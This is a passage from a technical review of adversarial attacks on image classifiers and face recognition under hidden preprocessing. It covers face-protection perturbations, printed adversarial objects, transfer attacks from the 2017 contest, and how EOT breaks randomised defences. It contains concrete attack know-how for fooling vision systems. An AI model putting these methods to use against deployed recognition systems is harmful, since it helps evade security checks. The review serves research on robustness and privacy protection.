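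The move to transformers also changes which losses cover unknown pooling. Matching the histogram of each channel across the tokens would still cover average and maximum pooling. It would not cover a class token, which always sits at the same position and may be the only token the system uses, yet contributes only one value in 197 to the histogram. It would also not cover ColPali's matching, which depends on which values occur together in a patch, though not on the order of the patches. To cover these two cases, an attacker would have to match the tokens themselves, as the tensor loss does, or add the class token and the matching score to the list of candidates.

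## Face recognition and photographed objects with hidden image processing

Before its network compares a face with others, a face recognition system crops the photograph to a box that a program called a detector draws around the face. Most systems then align the face by rotating and scaling it until the eyes, nose and mouth sit at standard positions, and shrink the result, often to 112 × 112 pixels. An attacker who does not know the detector does not know which part of the photograph the network will receive, or at what scale.

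Many attacks on these systems are meant to protect people. A person alters their photographs before posting them, so that a company collecting pictures from the web cannot match them to new photographs of that person. In *LowKey*, Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) released a tool that does this. At each optimization step, LowKey detects, aligns and resizes the altered face, uses four networks to compare its descriptor with the original's, and adjusts the image to make the descriptors differ more. It does this for both a sharp and a blurred copy, and penalizes visible changes.

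### A different detector

Croft and colleagues measured how much the detector matters using a single-network version of LowKey, the momentum iterative method (MIM) and TIP-IM. TIP-IM pulls the descriptor towards those of other people's faces and randomly rotates and shifts the picture during optimisation. All three attacks used ArcFace, and the attacker had its parameters. The researchers altered 3,000 photographs, ten of each of 300 celebrities. They prepared every attack for each of seven detectors and tested each version with all seven.

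The table gives some of the results for LowKey. Each cell shows the similarity between the altered photograph and the original, which the attacker wants to be low, followed by the success rate in brackets.

| Detector used for the attack | Same detector in the system | RetinaFace | Dlib | OpenCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | −0.58 (100%) | −0.01 (99%) | 0.56 (96%) | 0.39 (66%) |
| MediaPipe | −0.60 (100%) | 0.68 (54%) | 0.42 (99%) | 0.67 (22%) |
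| Centerface | −0.61 (100%) | 0.70 (53%) | 0.72 (80%) | 0.71 (22%) |

The paper's headline figure of 78 percent comes from the largest drop, from 100 to 22 percent. The wrong crop explains only part of this drop, because OpenCV is also a hard system to evade. Every attack prepared for another detector had its lowest success rate under OpenCV. The systems also have different thresholds. The attack prepared for MTCNN leaves photographs more similar to the originals under Dlib than under OpenCV but succeeds more often under Dlib, so Dlib's threshold must be much higher.

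The paper also gives no success rate for unaltered photographs. Nine in ten comparisons are between different photographs of the same person, and some of those would fail to match without any attack. LowKey images prepared for Centerface succeeded 84 percent of the time under MediaPipe, even though their similarity to the originals was still 0.74, so it is unclear how much of that success the attack caused. The similarities are easier to interpret because an unaltered photograph has a similarity of 1 to itself. By this measure, preparing images for the wrong detector always weakened LowKey, raising the similarity by 0.33 to 1.36.

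YOLOv8, MTCNN and RetinaFace draw similar boxes around faces, and LowKey images prepared for one of them succeeded at least 98 percent of the time with the other two. In general, though, the overlap between boxes is a poor predictor of how much an attack weakens when the detector changes. For attacks prepared with Centerface, it explained only 15 percent of the variation.

In all these tests, the system reused the box from the unaltered photograph. A real system would run its detector on the altered photograph, and the attack itself moves the box slightly. When the attacker and the system both used MTCNN, the old and new boxes for LowKey images overlapped by 94 percent (their shared area divided by their combined area). For a square box, this is equivalent to a sideways shift of about 3 percent of its width. Using the new box raised the similarity from −0.58 to −0.30, weakening the attack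 even though the attacker knew both the network and the detector. The similarity for MIM rose from −0.16 to 0.00, while that for TIP-IM, which shifts the picture during optimisation, hardly changed.

### Averaging over crops and sizes

To make the attacks less sensitive to the crop, Croft and colleagues averaged the loss over nine versions of the picture. Five used crops from different detectors, and four used random rescaling by a factor between 0.5 and 2, each with a randomly chosen interpolation method. When they added this averaging to the attacks prepared for MTCNN, LowKey's success under OpenCV rose from 66 to 90 percent, and it reached 100 percent under each of the other detectors.

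The recovery is much smaller when measured by similarity. Under OpenCV, the similarity is −0.60 for a LowKey attack prepared for OpenCV, 0.39 for one prepared for MTCNN, and 0.16 for the averaged attack. Averaging therefore recovered 24 of the 34 lost percentage points of success, but less than a quarter of the lost reduction in similarity. It also weakened the attack under MTCNN, where the similarity rose from −0.58 to −0.17 even though the success rate stayed at 100 percent.

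According to the paper, the method improves transfer by up to 27 percent. The largest gain in success is under OpenCV, where the rate rises from 66 to 90 percent, an increase of 24 percentage points, or 36 percent of the original rate. The 27 percent figure probably comes from dividing the 24 points by the new rate instead of the old one.

None of these results clearly measures success on held-out configurations. The five detectors the attack averaged over and the seven it was tested on all came from DeepFace, a Python library. If the attack drew a new set of five at every step, it almost certainly averaged over every test detector eventually. If it drew five only once, it left some test detectors out, but Croft and colleagues do not say which ones. The 90 percent is therefore best read as success on the candidate set (C in the earlier notation), and the study reports no figure for H.

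Croft and colleagues argue that averaging did not make the changes more visible, since the mean peak signal-to-noise ratio was 12.54 decibels before averaging and 12.50 after. But they changed pixels by at most 12 grey levels, which cannot bring this ratio below 26.5 decibels. They must have calculated it on some other scale, so the two figures can be compared with each other but don't show how visible the changes are.

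### Why interpolation mattered so little

In the interpolation tests, Croft and colleagues kept the MTCNN crop and changed only the resizing method. LowKey's similarity stayed between −0.45 and −0.59 in all 16 combinations of nearest-neighbour, bilinear, bicubic and area resizing, which takes a plain average. This seems to conflict with the retrieval experiments, where a 12-pixel gap between the engine's image size and the nearest candidate coincided with a 42 percent drop in the score.

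Several differences could explain it. Croft and colleagues turned on anti-aliasing where it applied, so the smoother methods all averaged over every pixel in the crop, whereas the retrieval code read only the two nearest values along each axis. They also kept the crop and output size fixed, so their methods sampled the face at the same positions and differed only in the weights, while the positions changed in the retrieval tests. Avoiding a match is also an easier goal than producing a concealed query.

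One attack, MIM, failed when Croft and colleagues prepared it with nearest-neighbour resizing. Under the other three resizing methods, the altered photographs had a similarity of 0.99 to the originals, so the attack had practically no effect. The cause is probably the dilution seen earlier in the four-pixel block. MIM changes only the pixels that nearest-neighbour resizing keeps, and if the face shrinks by a factor of four along each side, averaging reduces the change to a sixteenth. LowKey's blur and TIP-IM's rotations spread the gradient to neighbouring pixels, which would protect those attacks from dilution.

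Dilution does not explain why MIM also did badly under nearest-neighbour resizing itself, with a similarity of 0.87. Perhaps the attack and the test kept slightly different pixels. Croft and colleagues do not discuss this result, and their conclusion that interpolation has no significant effect should make an exception for this case.

### Aligned faces

Croft and colleagues left alignment out of their study, as does most of the field. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) reviews, mostly from released code, how 13 face-protection methods were evaluated. Only TIP-IM's evaluation detected and aligned faces before scoring. Most of the others shrank the whole photograph or cropped it to a detector's box. Ten of the 13 also used the same four thresholds, which date from 2021 or earlier. On whole photographs, these thresholds accept 2.3 to 5.4 percent of pairs of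 strangers instead of the intended 1 percent.

Parlayıcı and colleagues measured this effect by putting the same altered photographs through both kinds of preprocessing. They computed each attack on three face networks and tested it on a fourth, so the target network was hidden too. The attacks were MIM and their own earlier method, which puts more of the allowed perturbation on the face. The table shows the share of 1,000 portraits that the system no longer matched to the person.

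| Attack and preprocessing used to compute it | Tested on whole photographs | Tested on aligned crops |
|---|---|---|
| MIM, whole photographs | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| MIM, both kinds of preprocessing | 68.2% | 74.6% |
| Face-weighted attack, whole photographs | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| Face-weighted attack, random scales | 91.9% | 92.2% |
| Face-weighted attack, both kinds of preprocessing | 95.9% | 98.2% |

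An attack computed on both the whole photograph and the aligned crop chooses between them at random in each step. It also adds small random errors to the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth. Random scaling alone, which Parlayıcı and colleagues liken to Croft and colleagues' method, gave about half the benefit.

Averaging over preprocessing raised MIM's success on whole photographs from 54.8 to 68.2 percent in the original configuration, where it usually lowers success. Parlayıcı and colleagues suggest that the variation acts as regularisation, which would keep the attack from fitting its three surrogates too closely. If so, averaging can improve success even on the original configuration when the network is also hidden.

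They also measured how much each step of the aligned pipeline contributed to the loss by adding the steps one at a time. For MIM, discarding everything outside the crop accounted for 4.7 percentage points of the loss, sampling the face at its new scale for 26.6, and rotation for 1.5. The attack also disturbed the detector's estimate of where the facial features were, which recovered 1.8 points. Croft and colleagues had found that such a disturbance weakens attacks, but their attacks were tied to one crop, while these were spread over the whole photograph.

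Parlayıcı and colleagues separately tested moving the sampling positions by half an output pixel while keeping the scale and crop fixed. MIM lost up to 55.5 points on a single network, and the face-weighted attack lost at most 3.5. MIM's changes consist mostly of fine detail. When the researchers computed these changes at 64 × 64 pixels and enlarged them to allow only coarse patterns, the average loss from the shift fell from 30.0 points to 1.2. But the coarse version was weaker to begin with, succeeding on 42.9 percent of whole photographs instead of 59.3. These results support the explanation that Croft and colleagues could change the interpolation safely because they did not move the sampling positions.

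The percentages in the table depend on the budget. In another run with MIM, aligned preprocessing lowered the attack's success rate by 2.7 percentage points at a budget of 8 grey levels, 22.2 at 16 and 5.2 at 32. The drop was small at the lowest budget because the attack rarely succeeded there anyway, and small at the highest because most attacks were strong enough to succeed despite the preprocessing. The mean change in similarity varied little across the budgets, from 0.028 to 0.037.

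Unlike Croft and colleagues, Parlayıcı and colleagues clearly held some configurations out:

- The attacks used only MTCNN during optimisation. With RetinaFace in the system, including alignment improved the face-weighted attack by 13.6 points, compared with 12.2 under MTCNN.
- On three newer networks that no attack had used as a surrogate, including alignment raised MIM's success on aligned crops from 1.9 to 47.3 percent, and the face-weighted attack's from 35.1 to 83.9 percent.
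- An attack prepared for whole photographs and 112-pixel aligned crops kept 87 to 101 percent of its gain at other output sizes and with a wider crop. It kept 72 to 78 percent when the system cropped to the detector's box without aligning the face.

The last case is the hardest test of the attack on unfamiliar preprocessing, because the other sizes and the wider crop differ little from what the attack was designed to handle.

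The aligned test predicted the real results better than the whole-photograph test did on Face++ and Amazon Rekognition, two commercial services whose preprocessing is secret. On Face++, its average error was 7.2 percentage points, compared with 31.7 for the whole-photograph test. Errors were larger on Rekognition, at 23.8 points for the aligned test and 48.2 for the whole-photograph test. For MIM on Face++, 13.1 percent of photographs were actually protected, while the aligned test predicted 13.0 percent and the whole-photograph test predicted 72.0 percent.

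Cherepanova and colleagues reported far better protection in 2021. When they applied LowKey to a person's stored photographs, Amazon Rekognition listed the right person among its 50 best matches for 2.4 percent of new photographs, down from 95.4 percent. But when they protected full-size photographs of ten people, the rate was 32.5 percent. They attribute the weaker protection to the hidden detection, alignment and rescaling, which alter large pictures more. These results are not comparable with those for MIM because LowKey has no fixed limit on how much it changes an image and leaves visible marks on the skin. The services may also have changed in the five years since.

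### Blur and compression

Cherepanova and colleagues also tested a hidden blur. When they blurred unprotected photographs, eight networks ranked the right person first for 84 to 90 percent of queries. This fell to 13 to 23 percent for LowKey images optimised without blur, and to at most 1 percent for those optimised with it. The attacker's blur had a standard deviation of 3 pixels and the system's 2 pixels, so an approximate match was enough.

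Compression mainly weakens fine patterns. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that when JPEG quality was lowered from 100 to 30, MIM's success rate fell from 55.9 to 28.7 percent, while the face-weighted attack's fell only from 93.2 to 92.0 percent. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) reports that at quality 50, only 56.5 percent of a perturbation's energy in fine patterns survives. Its method protects photographs from people who want to train deepfake generators on them. It averages over JPEG settings and treats JPEG's rounding step as the identity when computing gradients. At equal picture quality, it outperformed the older PhotoGuard at all nine JPEG settings tested, though the two methods also differ in ways unrelated to JPEG.

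### Printed objects

An attacker who puts an object in front of a camera cannot list the possible configurations, because no formula describes the effects of the printer, the light and the camera exactly. Athalye and colleagues approximated these effects with a distribution of simulated transformations. Their attacks succeeded 96.4 percent of the time for flat images and 83.4 percent for three-dimensional objects in simulated tests that used the same distribution they had optimised over. For a physical test, they 3D-printed a turtle that they wanted the classifier to label as a rifle and a baseball that they wanted it to label as an espresso.

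Colours varied from one print to the next, so Athalye and colleagues included random colour errors in the optimisation, multiplying each colour channel by between 0.7 and 1.3 and shifting it by up to 15 percent of its range. They also varied the brightness from half to double and added camera noise. They then took 100 photographs of each printed object while walking around it.

| Object | Attacker's class | Another wrong class | Correct class |
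|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier had recognised the unaltered prints every time. Many of the other wrong answers were close to the attacker's choice, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball.

These photographs are a stricter test than new draws from the simulation, because the real printer and camera were not in the candidate set. An attacker evidently does not need an exact model of the camera if the approximate model varies widely enough to cover the real camera's behavior. Wider variation, however, requires a larger adversarial change. Athalye and colleagues expect a more accurate model of the printer would have allowed a smaller one. In their simulations, the mean change per pixel was about 100 times as large for three-dimensional objects as for flat images.

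The experiment covers two objects and one classifier, and the attacker had the classifier's parameters. Athalye and colleagues chose the viewpoints by hand. They did not print versions computed without EOT, so they could not measure how much the averaging helped. They also stress that the method offers no guarantee under conditions outside the chosen distribution.

An attacker can also exploit differences between cameras' image processors, which turn raw sensor readings into finished pictures. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) describes an attack meant to make a classifier mislabel images from one camera while still correctly labelling images from another. The attack adds a loss that rewards error on the first camera to one that penalises any change on the second.

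### Simple transformations in place of unknown ones

An attacker who can't guess the kind of transformation can prepare for a broad mixture of simple ones. Xu and Singh (2022) tried this in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* with universal perturbations, which are single patterns that cause errors when added to most images. They had in mind something like a sticker on a camera lens, where weather or printing distorts the pattern itself. They trained one pattern on random combinations of three basic distortions, which change its position, its colours and its mix of coarse and fine detail. For comparison, they trained another on fog.

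They scored each pattern by the share of its randomly distorted versions that still fooled the Inception-v3 classifier on more than 60 percent of images.

| Training distortions | Tested with fog | Tested with JPEG compression | Tested with rotation, shifts, shear, scaling and brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic mixture | 78.8% | 73.3% | 58.3% |
| Fog | 95.2% | 3.9% | 0.1% |

Under fog, a pattern trained for fog scored 16 points higher than the basic mixture. It also scored 69.5 percent under snow, but no more than about 21 percent under any other distortion. A pattern trained for the distortions in the last column scored 86.4 percent on them, 28 points above the basic mixture. An attacker who is unsure of the distortion would use the basic mixture and accept its lower scores in these cases.

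These numbers do not apply directly to uploaded photographs because Xu and Singh distorted the pattern before adding it to the image, whereas a website compresses the finished picture. They also did not test the pattern physically because they had no equipment to print transparent stickers.

Their paper does include a useful rule for how many transformations a test needs. To estimate a success rate to within ψ with probability 1 − φ, it is enough to draw

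n ≥ ln(2/φ) / (2ψ²)

independent transformations. For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95 percent confidence, that is 738. With 100 draws the guaranteed margin is nearly 14 points, so the turtle's 82 percent would be a rough estimate even if Athalye and colleagues had chosen the viewpoints at random.

### Painted faces

A test on painted faces shows how far results can fall when the optimisation includes no camera model. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) designed face paint patterns of coloured stripes and chevrons. They optimised each pattern on one face network by overlaying it on existing photographs, without randomly varying the light or viewpoint. To choose among the patterns, they had an image generator add them to portraits. They then painted three patterns on 20 volunteers and tested 1,120 photographs on ten networks.

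| Pattern | Mean accuracy on generated images | Mean accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 88.0% | 94.9% |
| Best optimised pattern | 26.2% | 80.2% |

The networks were right on 99.5 percent of the real photographs of unpainted faces. The pattern that worked best on the generated images also worked best on real skin, so the generated images were useful for ranking patterns, but the effect on real skin was much smaller. The pattern was weaker even against TransFace, the network used to compute it, which was 49.7 percent accurate on the generated images and 90.7 percent accurate on the real ones.

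Some of the difference may come from the photographs. Borsukiewicz and colleagues took all of each person's pictures on the same day, in even light and at high quality, which makes faces easier to recognise than in everyday pictures. The paint lowered the similarity between photographs of the same person, but often not below the threshold. Several volunteers reported that their phones would not unlock while they wore it, perhaps because phones use stricter thresholds, but the study did not measure this.

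## Hidden networks and randomised defences

In most of the experiments with faces and printed objects, the attacker had access to the network and lacked only some of the preprocessing. Google Brain's 2017 contest hid both the network and the preprocessing. Teams submitted their attacks and defences as programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence, so attackers could not inspect or query the systems they would face. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

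Kurakin and colleagues, who report on the contest, used 5,000 images that no team had seen. They split them into batches of 100 and drew a perturbation budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 grey levels for each batch. An attack had 500 seconds per batch, or five seconds per image, which limited how many networks and transformations it could average over. These are the success rates over all defences:

| Attack | Average | Against the most resistant defence |
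|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, winning team | 78.2% | 13.6% |
| Untargeted, Huang (second) | 77.7% | 34.1% |
| Untargeted, best baseline (one full-size step) | 34.6% | 1.7% |
| Targeted, winning team | 40.2% | 0% |
| Targeted, Huang (second) | 36.9% | 0% |
| Targeted, best baseline (20 small steps) | 20.0% | 0% |

Huang's untargeted attack almost matched the winner's on average and did much better in the worst case. Both teams averaged over ordinary networks and networks hardened by training on adversarial examples. Huang also averaged over small random projective transformations, which may explain his better worst-case result, but he reported no untargeted test without them.

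### The second-placed attack on unfamiliar networks

Huang's attack averaged over seven classifiers, two of which were hardened. With the random transformations included, the attack took 421 of the 500 seconds allowed on a typical batch.

Before the contest ended, Huang tested the untargeted attack with a budget of 16 on 18,000 ImageNet pictures, including on three networks that he had left out of the ensemble:

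| Network | In the ensemble? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | yes | 96.7% |
| ResNet-50 | yes | 92.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | yes | 92.3% |
| Inception v4 | no | 91.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, hardened | yes | 87.4% |
| Inception v3, hardened | yes | 83.7% |
| Inception v3, hardened on examples from two other networks | no | 62.8% |
| Inception v3, hardened on examples from three other networks | no | 58.1% |

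The generalisation gap is almost zero for ordinary networks and about 25 percentage points for hardened ones. The figures are slightly too high for every network except Inception v3, because Huang selected pictures that Inception v3 classified correctly, and the other networks would have misclassified some of them even without an attack.

Another contestant's data show that adding networks to an ensemble can also reduce transfer. Yerkebulan Berdibekov attacked three sets of networks with a budget of 16 and tested the images on Inception v4, which was in none of the sets. Images computed on seven ordinary networks caused errors 80.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.9 percent for four hardened networks and 62.5 percent for a mixture of five ordinary and four hardened networks. The mixture worked much better against hardened networks, but all the hardened networks in his test belonged to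 the ensemble. The percentages are all multiples of 1/160, so he probably used only 160 images.

FatFingers, the team that came third in the targeted-attack track, found that a targeted attack computed on one network almost never produced the chosen class on another. The winning team also saw no targeted transfer, so it attacked several public networks that it expected defenders to use. Its 40.2 percent score therefore probably reflects how many defenders had built on those networks, with some private processing added, rather than success against unknown ones.

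### Random resizing and shifting inside the attack

Two methods from the following two years became standard parts of transfer attacks. The first, input diversity (DI), came from Cihang Xie and several colleagues, whose defence in the contest had randomly resized and padded each image. They moved the same operation into the attack. At each step, the attacker applies it to the current image with a fixed probability, then takes the gradient. This is EOT with one sample per step, but the attacker uses the variation to keep the perturbation from fitting the surrogate too closely, and doesn't expect the target to resize images at random. Zhao and colleagues' comparison with VT showed that averaging over more copies per step makes DI stronger.

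Translation-invariant attacks, which members of the winning team introduced in 2019, average the gradient over shifted copies of the image. Shifts of up to seven pixels in each direction make 15 × 15 = 225 copies, which would be expensive to run through the network. But a convolutional network reacts in almost the same way to a slightly shifted picture, so the gradient for a shifted copy is roughly the original gradient, shifted. The average over all copies is then approximately

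W ∗ ∇J(x)

where W is a grid of weights for the shifts and ∗ is convolution, the operation that blurs a picture. One gradient and one blur replace 225 gradients. The blur also removes fine detail from the perturbation, and coarse patterns tend to survive resizing and small shifts better, as the retrieval and face experiments showed.

Attackers have since refined their methods in many ways, but hidden networks remain a serious obstacle. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 evaluation, plain averaging over four networks reached an untargeted success rate of 52.2 percent on held-out models. Huang's higher rate of 91.7 percent was on Inception v4, a close relative of two networks in Huang's ensemble, while the 2026 targets included vision transformers. In the 2026 evaluation's targeted test, DeCoWA reached 20.7 percent, well above the near-zero rates of 2017, although the networks differ and the attack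 took 300 steps.

### Secret settings, random settings and unknown networks

Defenders have tried hiding the preprocessing, randomising it, and hiding the network. Each poses a different problem for an attacker, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

With a fixed secret setting, the system processes every input the same way, but the attacker doesn't know how. For example, a defender might resize all images to 310 pixels and keep that size secret. An attacker who has the network can average over plausible sizes. If the attacker learns the size, the protection is gone. Because the setting is fixed, an image that fools the system once will keep fooling it.

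If the defender draws a new setting at random for each input, there may be no secret setting to leak. The defender can publish the whole procedure, because even the defender does not know the next draw. But the attacker can then sample settings from the same distribution and does not have to guess which ones are possible. The attacker may also get several tries. An image that succeeds on 30 percent of draws has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten submissions, if the service accepts them all.

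An attacker who doesn't know the target network can't compute its gradient. Averaging over image sizes on a different network doesn't provide that gradient, so the attacker needs surrogates that resemble the target, or queries to it.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes between knowing a transformation and having access to it. An attacker who can run a fixed transformation and backpropagate through it does not need to know what it is. A random transformation makes a white-box attack partly black-box, because the attacker cannot run the transformation with the same random values the system will use.

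Papers use "white-box" and "grey-box" inconsistently for these cases. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner suggest stating whether the attacker knows the architecture, the parameters, the training data and method, and the random draws or their distribution, and whether the attacker can send queries. They argue that a convincing test should reveal at least the architecture and training method and allow queries. In their white-box tests, the attacker knows the distribution of the random settings but not the values drawn.

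### Preprocessing kept secret

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, gave the attacker the network's architecture and parameters but concealed the preprocessing. They tried five operations:

- cropping 30 random pieces of 90 × 90 pixels from a 224 × 224 image, enlarging them and averaging the network's predictions
- reducing each colour value to 3 bits
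- JPEG compression at quality 75
- dropping random pixels and reconstructing the smoothest picture consistent with the rest (total variance minimisation)
- rebuilding the picture from 5 × 5 patches of clean photographs, chosen from a database of a million (image quilting)

They first put each operation in front of an ordinary ResNet-50, which classified 76 percent of clean images correctly. Without preprocessing, the four attacks fooled the network nearly every time. Cropping raised accuracy to between 40 and 60 percent, and the reconstruction and quilting methods to between 30 and 40 percent.

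They then trained new networks on preprocessed images and computed new attacks on those networks, again leaving out the preprocessing. Accuracy under the iterative attack was 43.9 percent with cropping, 41.0 percent with pixel dropping and 33.2 percent with quilting. The headline claim that the best defence stops 90 percent of black-box attacks comes from a much easier test. In that test, the attacker had computed the adversarial images for the ordinary ResNet-50, while the system used both hidden preprocessing and a retrained network.

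Guo and colleagues concluded that randomness was particularly important to a strong defence, but none of their attacks took it into account. In the notation introduced earlier, all of these figures therefore measure M, the success of an attack prepared for the wrong configuration. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner prepared their attacks for each defence. They used EOT for cropping, treated JPEG and colour reduction as the identity when computing gradients, and combined the two methods for pixel dropping and quilting. With the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered, accuracy under the strongest defence fell to 0 percent, and every targeted attack succeeded.

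This broke the defence for an attacker who knows how the preprocessing works, but it did not refute the claim that hidden preprocessing obstructs an attacker who does not. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner note that quilting may be more robust if the attacker does not know every detail of the process.

A secret setting gives more protection when the attacker has more alternatives to consider. The 60 combinations of resolution, interpolation and JPEG quality counted earlier amount to less than 6 bits of secrecy, and an attacker can average over all of them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that common preprocessing pipelines are also few enough for attackers to approximate. It proposes encrypting the input with the AES cipher under a secret key, 16 bytes at a time, before passing it to the model. Changing one byte then scrambles the whole 16-byte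 block in a way the attacker cannot predict, and there are at least 2¹²⁸ possible keys.

Encryption keeps identical blocks identical but destroys similarity. The model therefore has to learn from encrypted data, and an image classifier would lose the smooth shapes and edges it depends on. An earlier proposal, *Blind Pre-Processing* (2018), hides the preprocessing in obfuscated hardware logic, gives users a key and refuses queries without it. It describes approximating the hidden function as close to impossible. That may be true for an attacker who cannot submit inputs, but a public service has to process inputs from strangers.

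### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes the defence that came second in the contest. The defence resizes a 299-pixel image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position on a 331 × 331 black square. An image of size r has (332 − r)² possible positions, which gives 12,528 patterns over all sizes. The network needs no retraining, and Inception v3 still classified 97.3 percent of clean test images correctly.

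Their contest entry combined random resizing and padding with a hardened network and scored 92.4 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for the same network alone. The attackers didn't know about the random layers. The entry also averaged across 30 patterns per image and flipped some of them left to right, so the improvement did not come from resizing and padding alone. The most effective attack still reduced its accuracy to 25.2 percent.

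In separate experiments, Xie and colleagues let the attacker prepare for no pattern, one pattern or 21 fixed patterns. They measured the accuracy of Inception v3 on newly drawn patterns under two attacks. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error, while the other takes a single step of 10 grey levels.

| Patterns the attacker prepared for | Accuracy under the smallest-change attack | Accuracy under the one-step attack |
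|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 52.4% |
| One | 97.4% | 51.8% |
| 21 | 62.9% | 32.8% |

The smallest-change attack left an accuracy of only 0.6 percent on the 21 candidate patterns used to prepare it. Its success rate fell from 99 percent on those patterns to 37 percent on new ones, a generalisation gap of 62 points. Making the smallest possible change leaves no margin for a new pattern, so this attack is a poor choice here, and the crude one-step attack did better.

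In their smallest experiment, Xie and colleagues computed attacks for images 330 pixels wide, then enlarged the attacked images by one pixel, without any randomness. This raised accuracy under the smallest-change attack from 2.6 to 97.8 percent. Much of the protection in their tests must therefore come from the mismatch in scale, which any fixed resizing would also produce if the attacker did not expect it.

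They considered an attack on all 12,528 patterns "computationally impossible" and doubted that it would converge, but an attacker doesn't need to use all of them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner drew new patterns at every step and reduced the accuracy of Inception v3 from 32.8 percent to zero, with a budget of 8 grey levels, compared with 10 for the one-step attack. They counted an image as a success only if the classifier got it wrong on all ten of ten draws. An image that fools the classifier on 90 percent of draws would pass this test only 35 percent of the time. They tested the ordinary Inception v3, not the hardened network in the contest entry.

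Defenders responded with more randomness. The Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) chooses several operations from a list of 25, gives each one random parameters and applies them in random order. It lasted about three years, until Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner broke it with the more accurate gradients described earlier. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* concludes more generally that adding randomness rarely helps a defence unless there is a principled reason for it.

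### How much randomness makes averaging necessary

Researchers generally explained these failures by saying that a single random draw gives the wrong gradient and EOT gives the right one. But Gao, Shumailov and colleagues found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that most of the broken defences would have failed even without EOT.

Gao and colleagues base their argument on the earlier point that, even with one sample per step, successive small steps average out some of the noise. To compare attacks fairly, they count the total number of gradients, which is the number of steps times the samples per step.

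The first defence tested rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way. On 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 8, an attack with ten steps and five samples per step succeeded every time, as did one with 50 steps and one sample per step. When aimed at a chosen class, each attack succeeded on 99.0 percent of images.

Then they repeated published attacks on five defences with the original code, reducing the samples per step to one and adjusting the number or size of the steps where necessary:

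| Defence | Published attack: gradients and success | One sample per step: gradients and success |
|---|---|---|
| Random cropping (Guo and colleagues) | 30,000; 100% | 1,000; 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding (Xie and colleagues) | 30,000; 100% | 200; 100% |
| Randomly switching off parts of the network | 5,000; 100% | 500; 100% |
| Keeping only the largest activations | 100,000; 100% | 40,000; 98.4% |
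| Testing whether an image reacts normally to noise | 4,000; 100% | 4,000; 96.1% |

Only the first two rows concern random preprocessing. In the second, 200 gradients were enough to attack 12,528 patterns, which Xie and colleagues had thought impossible. The defence in the fourth row isn't random; Gao and colleagues included it because the published attack relied heavily on averaging over random noise.

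For cropping, Gao and colleagues had to make the steps 100 times smaller. Single-sample attacks generally need smaller steps than attacks that average gradients, because each individual gradient is noisy. A tester who turns off EOT without reducing the step size could wrongly conclude that the randomness was protecting the system.

EOT did help when there was more randomness. To find how much was needed, Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise to images with pixel values from 0 to 1 and varied its standard deviation. At 0.25, a plain attack with enough steps did well. At 0.5, a targeted attack with 100 steps and ten samples per step succeeded on 40.3 percent of images, compared with 34.8 percent for 1,000 steps with one sample each, though both used 1,000 gradients. A standard deviation of 0.5 is half the full range of brightness, far more noise than any ordinary image pipeline adds.

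This matters for an attacker who doesn't know a system's settings, but it does not remove their need for averaging. Gao and colleagues' attacks used one sample per step instead of averaging several, but they drew each sample from the defender's own distribution, so they still accounted for many configurations. When an attacker leaves out the preprocessing altogether, as in the first row of Xie and colleagues' table, the smallest-change attack almost always fails and the one-step attack fails about half the time.

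### Protection and accuracy

More randomness would seem to be the obvious remedy, but it makes the classifier worse on ordinary images. Defenders usually correct this by training the network on randomly transformed images until it gives the same answer whatever the draw. Gao and colleagues call this property invariance:

F(t(x)) = F(x) for every image x and every transformation t in the range

If this holds exactly, the preprocessing changes none of the classifier's predictions, including those on adversarial examples, so the defended classifier is as easy to fool as the original.

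They illustrate the steps in between with single-number inputs. Numbers from class +1 have a mean of 1 and numbers from class −1 a mean of −1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier predicts the class from the sign. The attacker can shift a number by up to 1. The defence adds a random amount with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Robustness is the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack. Multiplying it by the accuracy gives the last column, the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right under attack.

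| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Robustness | Right under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random shift added | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Threshold moved to suit the shifted inputs | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

(One passage in the appendix gives 67.7 percent for the robustness in the second row, but the paper's formula gives 70.4.)

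The last column shows that the random shift appears to raise robustness by 11 points only because it makes the classifier misclassify some inputs before the attack, and the attack would otherwise have succeeded on those inputs. Retraining and voting restore accuracy and remove the apparent gain. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' interpretation that the apparent robustness of such defences comes from the errors they introduce. Gao and colleagues prove for this model that robustness strictly decreases as invariance increases.

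In a real network the pattern is similar but less tidy. On ten ImageNet classes, they applied up to six of BaRT's transformations to a network before and after training it on transformed images. Training raised accuracy above 90 percent and the attack's success to nearly 100 percent. The attack took 200 steps and did not use EOT. On CIFAR-10, they used random noise and aimed for a chosen class:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Accuracy before and after training | Attack success before and after training |
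|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% → 83.6% | 52.1% → 63.1% |
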